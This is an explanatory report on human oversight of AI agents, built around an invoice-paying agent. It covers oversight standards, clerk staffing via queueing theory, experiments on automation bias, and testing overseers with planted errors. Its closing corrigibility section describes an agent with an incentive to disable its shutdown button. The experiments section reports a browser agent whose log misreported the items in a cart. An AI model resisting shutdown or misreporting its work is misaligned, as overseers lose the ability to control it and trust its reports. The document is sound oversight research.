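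"Out of the loop" can describe a system's design, as Human Rights Watch used it, or a person's state of mind. Psychologists who study automation, such as Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris in 1995, use it for people who are still officially in charge but have lost track of what the machine is doing.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without them. A person is on the loop if they stand outside the normal chain of decisions but can prevent, change or override its results. For the invoice agent, the clerk is in the loop if the payment waits when they do nothing, and on the loop if it goes out anyway.

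Baum and Laux conclude that human oversight always means being on the loop, because someone who must take part in every decision is part of the process and, in that role, does not oversee it. AESIA, by contrast, generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even at high volume, because a later check may not undo the harm to someone's rights.

AESIA worries about harm that nobody can reverse, while Baum and Laux worry about approvers who don't scrutinise what they approve. American officials quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) similarly said that a weapons operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike exercises little judgement. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a clerk who approves payments and can also pause the agent has both roles. But Baum and Laux are right that an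 approval step alone is little evidence of effective oversight.

The loop terms also don't specify how quickly the person must act or how much they review. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026), a legal scholar points out that monitoring can cover every output or only samples, and sometimes starts only when an affected person requests it.

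The terms also do not specify whether the overseer judges independently. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between complementary and hybrid arrangements. In a complementary arrangement, the person and the system each form their own judgement. In a hybrid one, how the system presents the case becomes part of the person's judgement. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary is in a hybrid arrangement. If the agent has misread an account number, the summary repeats the mistake and the clerk unknowingly approves it.

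The same problem could arise in human-machine teaming, in which people and an AI system share a task. SC 42 registered a new project on teaming (25880) on 17 June 2026. ISO/IEC's *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* (2026) is for everyone who develops, produces or uses AI applications. ETUC lists two related projects, a general framework (25589) and a collection of use cases (42109) that records, among other things, the type of relation between human and machine. The published scope of 25880 does not mention oversight. A clerk who is both the agent's teammate and its overseer needs evidence not written by the agent, such as the original invoice.

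### Risk scenarios and reaction times

The headings of prEN 18229-3 follow the steps of a procedure and don't use terms such as "human in the loop". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) presented the draft to German readers on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described oversight as a planned topic of Part 1 of the series, along with logging and transparency. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the new part is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector.

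The draft is for sale, but DIN has published its table of contents. Clause 5.2, on integrating oversight with risk management, has six headings:

1. Identification of risk scenarios
2. Reaction timeframe
3. Selection and documentation of measures
4. Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention
5. Overload and conflict
6. Review of oversight assignments

These headings give the steps but not the thresholds, so they do not show how strict the draft is. The order is sensible, though. A company that starts from what could go wrong may find that it needs more people or a slower system, while one that starts from its existing staff will be tempted to call whatever they can manage "oversight". VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, likewise describes oversight as a risk control that the provider has to implement and verify within its risk management.

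Suppose the invoice agent's company has grown. The agent now makes 2,000 payments in an eight-hour working day, and its control module flags 2% of them, or 40. The AI Act would probably not class this agent as high-risk, so the company would be following the procedure by choice. It might identify these scenarios, all invented:

| Scenario | Time until the harm is hard to undo | Who or what could notice | Suitable measure |
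|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details | Two hours, while the company can recall the payment | The control module, which compares account numbers | Alert-triggered intervention |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Weeks, since an honest supplier will refund the money | Whoever checks the suppliers' statements | Retrospective review |
| A new version misreads invoices in ways nobody expected | Unknown | A clerk who watches the first days | Continuous monitoring |
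| An intruder sends instant transfers | About ten seconds | Nobody in time | Automatic limit |

The reaction timeframe follows from the time budget for a handover. With the earlier figures for the fraud scenario, the module may take 15 minutes to raise the alert, and a slow case takes the clerk 40 minutes. An alert can therefore wait up to 120 − 15 − 40 = 65 minutes for a free clerk.

### Three kinds of measure

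Clause 5.3 of the draft has a heading for each kind of measure in the table except the automatic limit. The three kinds with headings differ in what prompts a person to get involved.

In a retrospective review, someone examines finished work at intervals. This suits harm that develops slowly, that the company can repair, or that shows only across many cases. For example, if the agent always pays small suppliers later than large ones, no single payment will look wrong. However, a review comes too late to protect the first victim of a sudden loss. It may also not satisfy the AI Act. The legal contribution to Langer and colleagues' report stresses that the Act requires oversight while the system is in use and an ability to intervene. An annual audit that ends in a filed report would hardly qualify, while a daily review by someone who can pause the agent is more likely to.

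With alert-triggered intervention, the overseer does other work until an alert arrives. This suits problems that a machine can recognise and that leave a person enough time to respond. For example, under the 2012 American directive on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh analyse, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should seek further input or end the engagement. The second option is important because nobody may answer. The main weakness of alerts is that they cover only problems for which someone has designed a warning.

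In continuous monitoring, a person watches the system while it runs. This is useful when nobody yet knows what problems to look for, or when there is too little time to call someone away from other work. It is also expensive and tiring. A clerk who watched all 2,000 payments would have about 14 seconds for each. The company might therefore use it for the first few days after an update and then return to alerts.

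*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly divides interventions into scheduled, conditional and real-time. It also requires organisations to define how overseers assess risks, reach decisions and record them. For the invoice agent, a useful record would list each scenario with its deadline, its measure, the person responsible and the assumptions behind the choice. AESIA adds that the system should log the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. A company can then see how often its clerks disagree with the agent. If they never do, either the agent performs very well or the clerks are not reviewing its work.

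### How many clerks the invoice agent needs

Validating every action, as AESIA recommends for most high-risk uses, would take 100 hours a day here (2,000 payments at three minutes each), the full working time of 12.5 clerks. For changed bank details, the module can detect the problem and a clerk has time to respond, so alert-triggered intervention is suitable.

A queue can form even if one clerk has enough time in an eight-hour day to review all 40 alerts. At an average of ten minutes each, the alerts take 6 hours and 40 minutes in total, but several may arrive together and some take much longer than ten minutes.

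Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of the delay. Let λ be the number of alerts per hour (here 5), μ the number one clerk can review per hour (6), and c the number of clerks on duty. The standard model assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The probability that an alert waits more than t hours is then

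P(wait > t) = B × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

where B is the probability that all the clerks are busy. With one clerk, B = λ/μ = 0.83. For a wait of 65 minutes, or 1.083 hours, this gives 0.83 × e^(−1.083) = 0.28, so more than a quarter of the alerts would wait too long.

With two clerks, B = 2r²/(1 + r), where r = λ/(2μ) is the share of their time they spend on alerts. Here r = 0.42 and B = 0.25. The probability falls to 0.25 × e^(−7.58), or about one alert in 8,000. Two clerks are therefore enough, and a third would add almost nothing at this alert rate.

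The next table shows when each arrangement fails if the company accepts that 1% of alerts wait too long.

| Clerks on duty | Alerts a day they could review without a break | Alerts a day before more than 1% wait too long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 20 |
| 2 | 96 | 66 |
| 3 | 144 | 113 |

Two clerks reach the limit at 66 alerts a day, when they are busy only 69% of the time. The share of alerts that wait too long then rises to about 9% at 80 alerts a day and 30% at 88. A cautious manager could accidentally delay the response to real fraud by having the module flag 4% of payments instead of 2%, which would produce 80 alerts a day.

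To keep two clerks on duty, the company also needs to train more than two people. If it trains three and each is at work on 85% of days, fewer than two will be there on about 6% of days. The agent should also send its last payment two hours before the clerks go home, so that the recall period ends while they are still there. This concentrates the 40 alerts into six hours and raises the share that wait too long to about one in 800, which is still acceptable.

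The calculation covers only the payments that the module flags. Suppose that 1% of payments are wrong, as in the earlier example, and that the module catches 16 of the 20 wrong ones each day. No clerk sees the other four. After handling the alerts, the two clerks have more than nine hours a day left between them, so they could spend three hours checking a random sample of 60 unflagged payments. But this sample would contain a wrong payment only about once every eight days. Checking suppliers' monthly statements would find double payments more reliably, and the company could focus the sample on new suppliers and unusual amounts.

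### When nobody can act in time

An instant transfer that takes ten seconds is too fast for clerks to stop, however many there are. The AI Act allows for such limits by requiring providers to build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible". The European draft also has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

One option is a limit that works without anyone intervening. VDE writes that providers must build in constraints the system cannot override. For the invoice agent, this could be a daily limit set at the bank. People would still choose the limit and later review what the agent did within it. As a general principle, AESIA states that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more checks and governance the system needs.

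A provider should first have to show that the speed is necessary. Paying an invoice can wait for a person, unlike fuel injection in an engine. If the company allows the agent to make only ordinary transfers with a recall period, real-time intervention becomes feasible again, and suppliers are paid a few hours later. "Technically infeasible" should not cover cases where waiting is merely inconvenient. It is not clear from the heading whether the draft sets such a test.

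### Overload, conflict and changing assignments

The queueing model assumes that alerts arrive independently, but they often do not. If 40 invoices with changed bank details arrive one morning and all produce alerts at the same moment, two clerks who spend ten minutes on each alert can start only 14 of them within 65 minutes. The other 26 wait too long, although the clerks could easily handle 40 alerts spread over the day.

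The module could combine alerts with a common cause, so that forty changed accounts at one supplier become a single case. It could also check for changed accounts before the agent sends a payment and hold suspicious payments, so that a late review would delay a payment instead of letting a fraud go through. Recalling payments would still be necessary for patterns that appear only after several have gone out.

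"Conflict" in the draft's heading could mean two overseers giving opposite instructions or one overseer with competing duties. For example, a clerk whose manager counts invoices paid per hour has a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. Adding a second clerk under the same target would not remove that reason. The company could leave time spent on alerts out of the target, or have someone outside the payments team review them.

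Assignments also go out of date. Clerks leave, suppliers change their invoice formats, and a new version of the agent may raise twice as many alerts as the old one. AESIA recommends paying particular attention to training whenever a new release changes the data or the model. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight becomes effective only through repeated evaluation and adjustment. The company could, for example, start training a third clerk when alerts average more than 50 a day over a week, so that the clerk is ready before the number reaches 66. It could also check the queueing estimate against the log of waiting times.

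### Roles and skills

AESIA's guide gives the most concrete public description of the people involved in oversight. AESIA wants a governance structure that includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, with procedures from design to use. The guide came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot programme for companies that have to meet the AI Act's requirements. It is not binding and predates the separate European draft on oversight.

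For the invoice agent, the division of work might look like this:

| Role | Decision | Necessary knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk on duty | Whether to recall or reject a flagged payment | Suppliers, invoices and common frauds |
| Treasurer | The payment limit and the number of clerks | The cost of errors and of delays |
| Engineer | Whether a new version may go live | Logs, alerts and how the agent fails |
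| Lawyer | Whether the procedure meets the company's legal duties | Contracts, data protection and AI law |
| Auditor | Whether the arrangement works | How to draw and judge a sample without the clerks' help |

These people need different views of the same system. AESIA illustrates this with an insulin pump for chronically ill patients. Doctors get information in medical terms so they can check the doses, technicians get the same information in technical terms, and patients get an explanation in the language a doctor would use with them. Similarly, the clerk needs to see the old and new account numbers next to the invoice, while the engineer needs to know which rule raised the alert.

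AESIA also recommends training people in the system's design, its monitoring interface and the governance procedures, then assessing what they have learned. A "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment, can show whether they rely too much on the system.

An overseer needs more than training to be effective. Langer and colleagues name four conditions: access to the relevant information, the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. A clerk who understands a suspicious payment but needs a manager's signature to recall it lacks the power to change the outcome. Two of the seminar's participants, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz, also argue that a person who oversees a system effectively is morally responsible for the result. If they are right, a company cannot fairly blame a well-meaning clerk for a loss the clerk had no power to prevent.

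### What the provider can leave to the deployer

The company using the invoice agent will usually have bought it from someone else. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system can build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must identify the deployer's measures before the system goes on the market, and they must be appropriate for the deployer to implement. A line in the manual such as "users should supervise the system" would be a poor way to meet this duty.

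AESIA lets the deployer choose between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight, while the provider supplies the technical means for either. It asks the deployer to document the chosen level and the accompanying procedure. The provider documents how the system supports that level and how to interrupt the system. This fits the Act if the deployer chooses among options the provider has already assessed. If a customer switched the invoice agent from approval to next-day review on its own initiative, it might remove the control on which the provider's whole risk assessment depends.

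Clause 5.4 of the draft has three headings on measures for the deployer, covering the conditions and documentation for such measures, limitations on residual risk, and specifications for notifications. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures are in place. Limiting it makes sense because the provider does not control the deployer's staffing. The invoice agent's provider might assume two clerks and expect one alert in 8,000 to wait too long. If a customer assigns only one clerk, 28% of alerts will wait too long, even with the same software.

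Notifications raise a similar difficulty. The provider's software may produce an alert promptly, but the customer decides whether it goes to a phone, a ticket system or a shared mailbox that staff check only once a week. The provider could specify how quickly an alert must reach a person, what it must contain and how the person confirms it. VDE expected the standard to require that the instructions for use include organisational measures and the skills overseers need. For the invoice agent, the instructions should also include the number of alerts per clerk that the provider assumed.

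Building that assumption into the software would be safer still. The agent could stop sending new payments when an alert has waited 50 minutes, and resume when the clerks have caught up. A customer with too few clerks would then pay its suppliers late and soon receive complaints from them.

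## Testing whether human overseers catch errors

The staffing figures for the invoice agent are based on the assumption that a clerk who opens an alert in time will also recognise the wrong payment. But a clerk may let a forged invoice through because the agent has marked the supplier as verified. A company can have enough clerks and a working stop button and still lose money this way, so it needs to measure how many errors its overseers find and correct.

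### Automation bias and fading attention

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a clerk overlooks a double payment that the control module did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when a clerk approves a changed account number because the agent marked it as verified, without looking at the invoice.

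*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system performs well. But if nothing goes wrong for a while, people may check less and less, which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". If an agent makes one error in 100 payments, for example, a clerk who checks them all will find nothing wrong 99 times.

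Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer on a blank dial for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, turned such findings into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that rarely changes. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the machine tends to fail in the hardest cases. The operator must also judge whether the machine is doing the job well, even though designers installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training,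 because its operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where the operator has to take over a running process. The clerk's position is easier because a payment can wait. But a clerk who started after the agent arrived might lack knowledge that earlier clerks gained by entering every payment by hand, such as the fact that a certain supplier never bills twice in one month.

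### People checking an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to the clerk's job. In it, 36 programmers each worked on six tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a "silent defect" that broke a requirement. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and change the code.

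Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The agent alone would have delivered all 71. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Programming skill seemed to help more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more errors.

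Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none worked out the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry recording that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

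The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although each format came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. The final study tested a new interface built around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

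The invoice agent's log could mislead a clerk in the same way. The steps "Read invoice, matched supplier, checked limit" describe a reasonable procedure, but the account number may still be wrong.

### Doctors with an AI adviser

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on exam-style questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

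The published counts also show how the AI would have done without them:

| Who answers | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing the AI's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |

With the AI's help, the physicians answered more accurately than they did alone, but less accurately than the AI alone. They gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. An experiment can therefore show a large benefit from combining people and AI even when the people overseeing the AI add more errors than they remove. The physicians could still be useful overseers in a clinic, where they can examine the patient and ask questions.

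Citations made the physicians trust the AI more, whether or not it was right. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 2 of 25 cases without such a citation. A convincing contract attached to a forged invoice might mislead the clerk in the same way.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. Under time pressure this happened no more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

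### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would keep a biased AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

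The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but the participants still followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Neither AI had much influence on individual choices, since people chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI rated that applicant clearly higher. The advice still changed the gender bias in their decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

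Gaudeul and colleagues call the pattern algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice even when it would help), not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. They tended to override the fair AI in favour of applicants they already preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. More scepticism towards machines would therefore not have solved the problem. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, recommends issuing guidelines on when to override the AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

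### Green's objection to oversight policies

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if overseers often fail. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

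An agency can evade restrictions on fully automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Letting officials override the algorithm helps little if they do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and these overrides disadvantaged Black defendants more often. "Meaningful" human involvement usually means that people are allowed to override the algorithm, understand it and do not rely on it too much. But explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the algorithm's output.

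The second half of Green's argument is political. An agency that promises human oversight can introduce an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

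Green argues that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show experimentally that people can oversee it. The public should then review and approve the justification. Green does not propose removing human overseers, but better overseers would not make this process unnecessary, because some systems would be unjust even if they made no errors.

The experiments since 2021 support a weaker form of the first half of Green's argument. People caught some errors in every experiment that counted them, but far fewer than a rule-maker might assume. For the invoice agent, a review that catches 39% of wrong payments may still be worth its cost. It becomes dangerous if the provider assumes in its risk assessment that the review catches 95%, because the company will then set its payment limits too high. The argument about blame depends less on experiments, since it applies wherever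 the overseer has less influence on the system than the people who chose it.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed and reply that oversight can work under certain conditions. They start from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk, and define more exactly the four conditions that Langer and colleagues also name. An overseer is effective if and only if all four hold:

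| Condition | What it requires | How the clerk could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The "reject" button does nothing once the bank has the order |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | The screen shows the agent's summary but not the invoice |
| Self-control | The overseer can decide on any available action and carry it out | After six hours of identical payments, the clerk's mind wanders |
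| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | The clerk's bonus depends on the number of payments |

Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires only the first three conditions, so Green's complaint about blame applies whenever the overseer lacked one of them. Overseers seem to sense this. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

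The conditions explain some of the experimental results well. The recruiters and bankers had full power over the choice and had been warned about the generic AI, but their pay depended on the chosen applicant's performance or repayment. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Their intentions did not fit the job of preventing discrimination, which nobody had really given them. The browser agent's users could correct any error they saw but often could not see the information they needed.

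Human overseers have also caught some errors outside the laboratory. Green cites a 2020 evaluation by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the phone call and the county's records, so they did not depend on the score to understand the case.

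The programmers are a harder test of the four conditions. They had the code, the requirements, the power to change anything and no obvious reason to want a bad result, yet they missed most silent defects. If not knowing about a defect counts as lacking epistemic access, then nearly every missed error shows that a condition was absent, and no experiment could count against the theory. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will work, so a company that meets all four still has to measure how many errors its clerks catch.

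The four conditions do suggest what to change when a test result is poor. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a payment should therefore take no more clicks than approving it. Sterz and colleagues add that overseers may stop overriding the system if they must file a report each time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job and interface design, and suggests that satisfying work makes overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, though it cannot rule out bad ones.

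### What a standard can require

The European draft prEN 18229-3 covers the subject in clause 5.5, "Automation bias and human factors". DIN's table of contents lists two parts, one on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it. Both begin on the same page as the next clause, so the two parts take up less than a page. That leaves little room for a detailed test procedure, so companies will probably have to design their own.

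Awareness is easier to comply with than testing, because a provider can simply add a warning to the manual and a slide to the training course. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act also refers to awareness. But the Joint Research Centre's participants who were warned about the generic AI followed that AI as often as others followed the fair one. A standard that required only awareness would achieve little, so the part on testing is more important.

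*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit human oversight. A tester can measure a stop button's delay on one device and expect the next device to behave the same way, but people differ. A useful requirement would therefore have to settle several points:

- The participants should resemble the real overseers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the American military academy West Point in 3.9%. A provider that tested only its own engineers might get a flattering result.
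- The test should cover both missing alerts and wrong advice. The West Point comparison, for example, measured only commission errors.
- The test should count wrongly rejected payments as well as missed errors, because a clerk who rejects everything catches every error.
- The requirement should state what any permitted error rate is a share of. In the dermatology experiment, wrong advice led physicians to give up a correct answer 17 times. That is 35% of the 48 cases where it could have happened, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions.
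- The company should record what it will change if the result is poor, such as the interface, the workload or the payment limit.

The provider can test the interface with typical users before selling the agent, but only the deployer can test its own clerks during a normal working week.

### A test with planted errors

The most direct method is to put known errors into the clerks' work and count how many they catch. Airports have long done this with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends something similar in a test environment, but a test during normal work tells a company more about normal work. For the invoice agent, it could go as follows:

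1. An auditor prepares 59 wrong payments of different kinds, such as changed accounts, duplicates and amounts that do not match the invoice.
2. The auditor mixes them into the clerks' ordinary queue over several weeks. The clerks know that tests take place but not when.
3. Software outside the agent keeps the planted payments from reaching the bank.
4. A planted error counts as caught only if the clerk takes the right action before the recall period ends. Noticing it is not enough, as the aquarium task showed.
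5. The clerks learn afterwards which errors they missed.

Suppose the clerks miss a share p of errors, and whether they miss one error doesn't affect whether they miss another. The probability that they catch all n errors is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. Clerks who miss 5% or more would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in 20, so a perfect score supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 errors the probability would be 0.051, which is above 0.05, so 59 is the smallest number of errors that gives this confidence.

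A perfect score is a harsh requirement, because even very good clerks will often fall short of it. The company can allow a few misses if it plants more errors. Each row of this table supports the same claim, a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence:

| Misses allowed | Errors to plant | Chance that clerks who miss only 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The company has to choose the row before the test starts and may not keep repeating the test until the clerks pass. Clerks who miss 5% of errors have about a 39% chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts at the 59-error test.

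Judging by the experiments, most overseers would fail all three versions of the test. A failed test is still useful because it measures the detection rate. If the clerks catch 41 of 59 errors, their true rate is probably between 57% and 80%. The company could replace the invented 70% in the earlier cost calculation with this range and reconsider which payments to review.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the planted errors are independent. If all 59 errors are changed account numbers, they test only one skill. Results for errors reviewed by the same clerk are also correlated, since a careful clerk catches most of them and a careless one misses many. Suppose ten clerks each receive six planted errors, and the correlation between results for the same clerk is 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, so the 60 errors provide about as much information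 as 30 independent ones. Catching all 60 would then support a claim that the miss rate is below roughly 9.5%, rather than below 5%.

### Why a good result can mislead

Real errors are usually rarer than planted ones, and people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of baggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

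A test takes a long time if errors are as rare in it as they are in normal work. If 1% of payments are wrong, the clerks would have to review 5,900 payments to meet 59 errors, which takes 295 hours at three minutes each. Testing them on payments that the control module has flagged is quicker because more of those are wrong. In the earlier example, 16 of the 40 daily alerts concern wrong payments, so a test in which 40% of the payments are wrong is realistic and takes about four days' worth of alerts. Testing them on the daily random sample of 60 unflagged payments takes much longer because the sample contains a wrong payment only about once in eight days. Planting one error a day would make errors about nine times as common as usual, and the test would still last 59 working days.

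The spacing of planted errors also matters. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from six people, but it suggests that alertness wears off quickly. A test with several planted errors in an afternoon may keep clerks more alert than they are on an ordinary day. Feedback may also change what the test measures. The programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them their first results. Feedback is useful for training, but a company that tests its clerks every spring cannot assume they will perform as well in autumn.

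The choice of errors affects the result even more. The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a tester could get almost any result in that range by choosing the tasks. An auditor can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Copying real past errors is of limited help because the company knows mainly about the ones somebody noticed. Errors that came to light through suppliers' complaints or bank statements are better models because the clerks had missed them. Even a test with these errors does not measure whether clerks would catch an invoice that a fraudster designed to pass the company's checks after studying them.

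The company should therefore compare the test results with the clerks' results on real payments. Suppose the clerks catch all 59 planted errors. Over the same months, they catch 12 real errors, but suppliers' statements later reveal 8 wrong payments that the clerks had reviewed and approved. The clerks missed at least 8 of 20 real errors, or 40%, and the company should base its payment limits on that figure.

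## Whether the system will accept correction and shutdown

A clerk who spots a forged invoice can stop the payment only if the invoice agent carries out the command to stop. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers this in its second condition of controllability, that the system can accept and execute a controller's instructions. The specification treats this as a matter of designing the system so that a command at a control point changes its state. But an agent that can carry out a stop command may still not do so, because stopping would interfere with the goal its developers trained it to pursue.

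Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask why such an agent would comply. Suppose the developers reward the invoice agent for every invoice it pays on time. It can't pay invoices while paused, so an agent that plans ahead could earn more reward by keeping the clerk away from the pause button, even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Words such as "prefer" here describe only what an agent reliably chooses.

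### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a stop button, or at least reports the fault.
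- It preserves people's ability to correct it and shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Removing an agent's incentive to resist correction or shutdown would be a better design than penalizing each kind of resistance. Soares and colleagues reject penalties because the agent would still gain from resisting and would look for ways to resist that the penalties do not cover. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

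"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) examines how hard it is to make a system accept correction and shutdown, using a simple agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any new systems it builds should also obey the button. Until someone presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

### Utility indifference

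A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. The simplest way to make an agent accept shutdown is to give it a fixed number of points, c, for shutting down on command. Suppose the invoice agent gets one point per paid invoice and expects to pay 100 today. The clerk has a 20% chance of pressing the shutdown button, and the agent could give up one point to disable it. The agent expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2c points if it leaves the button alone and 99 points if it disables it.

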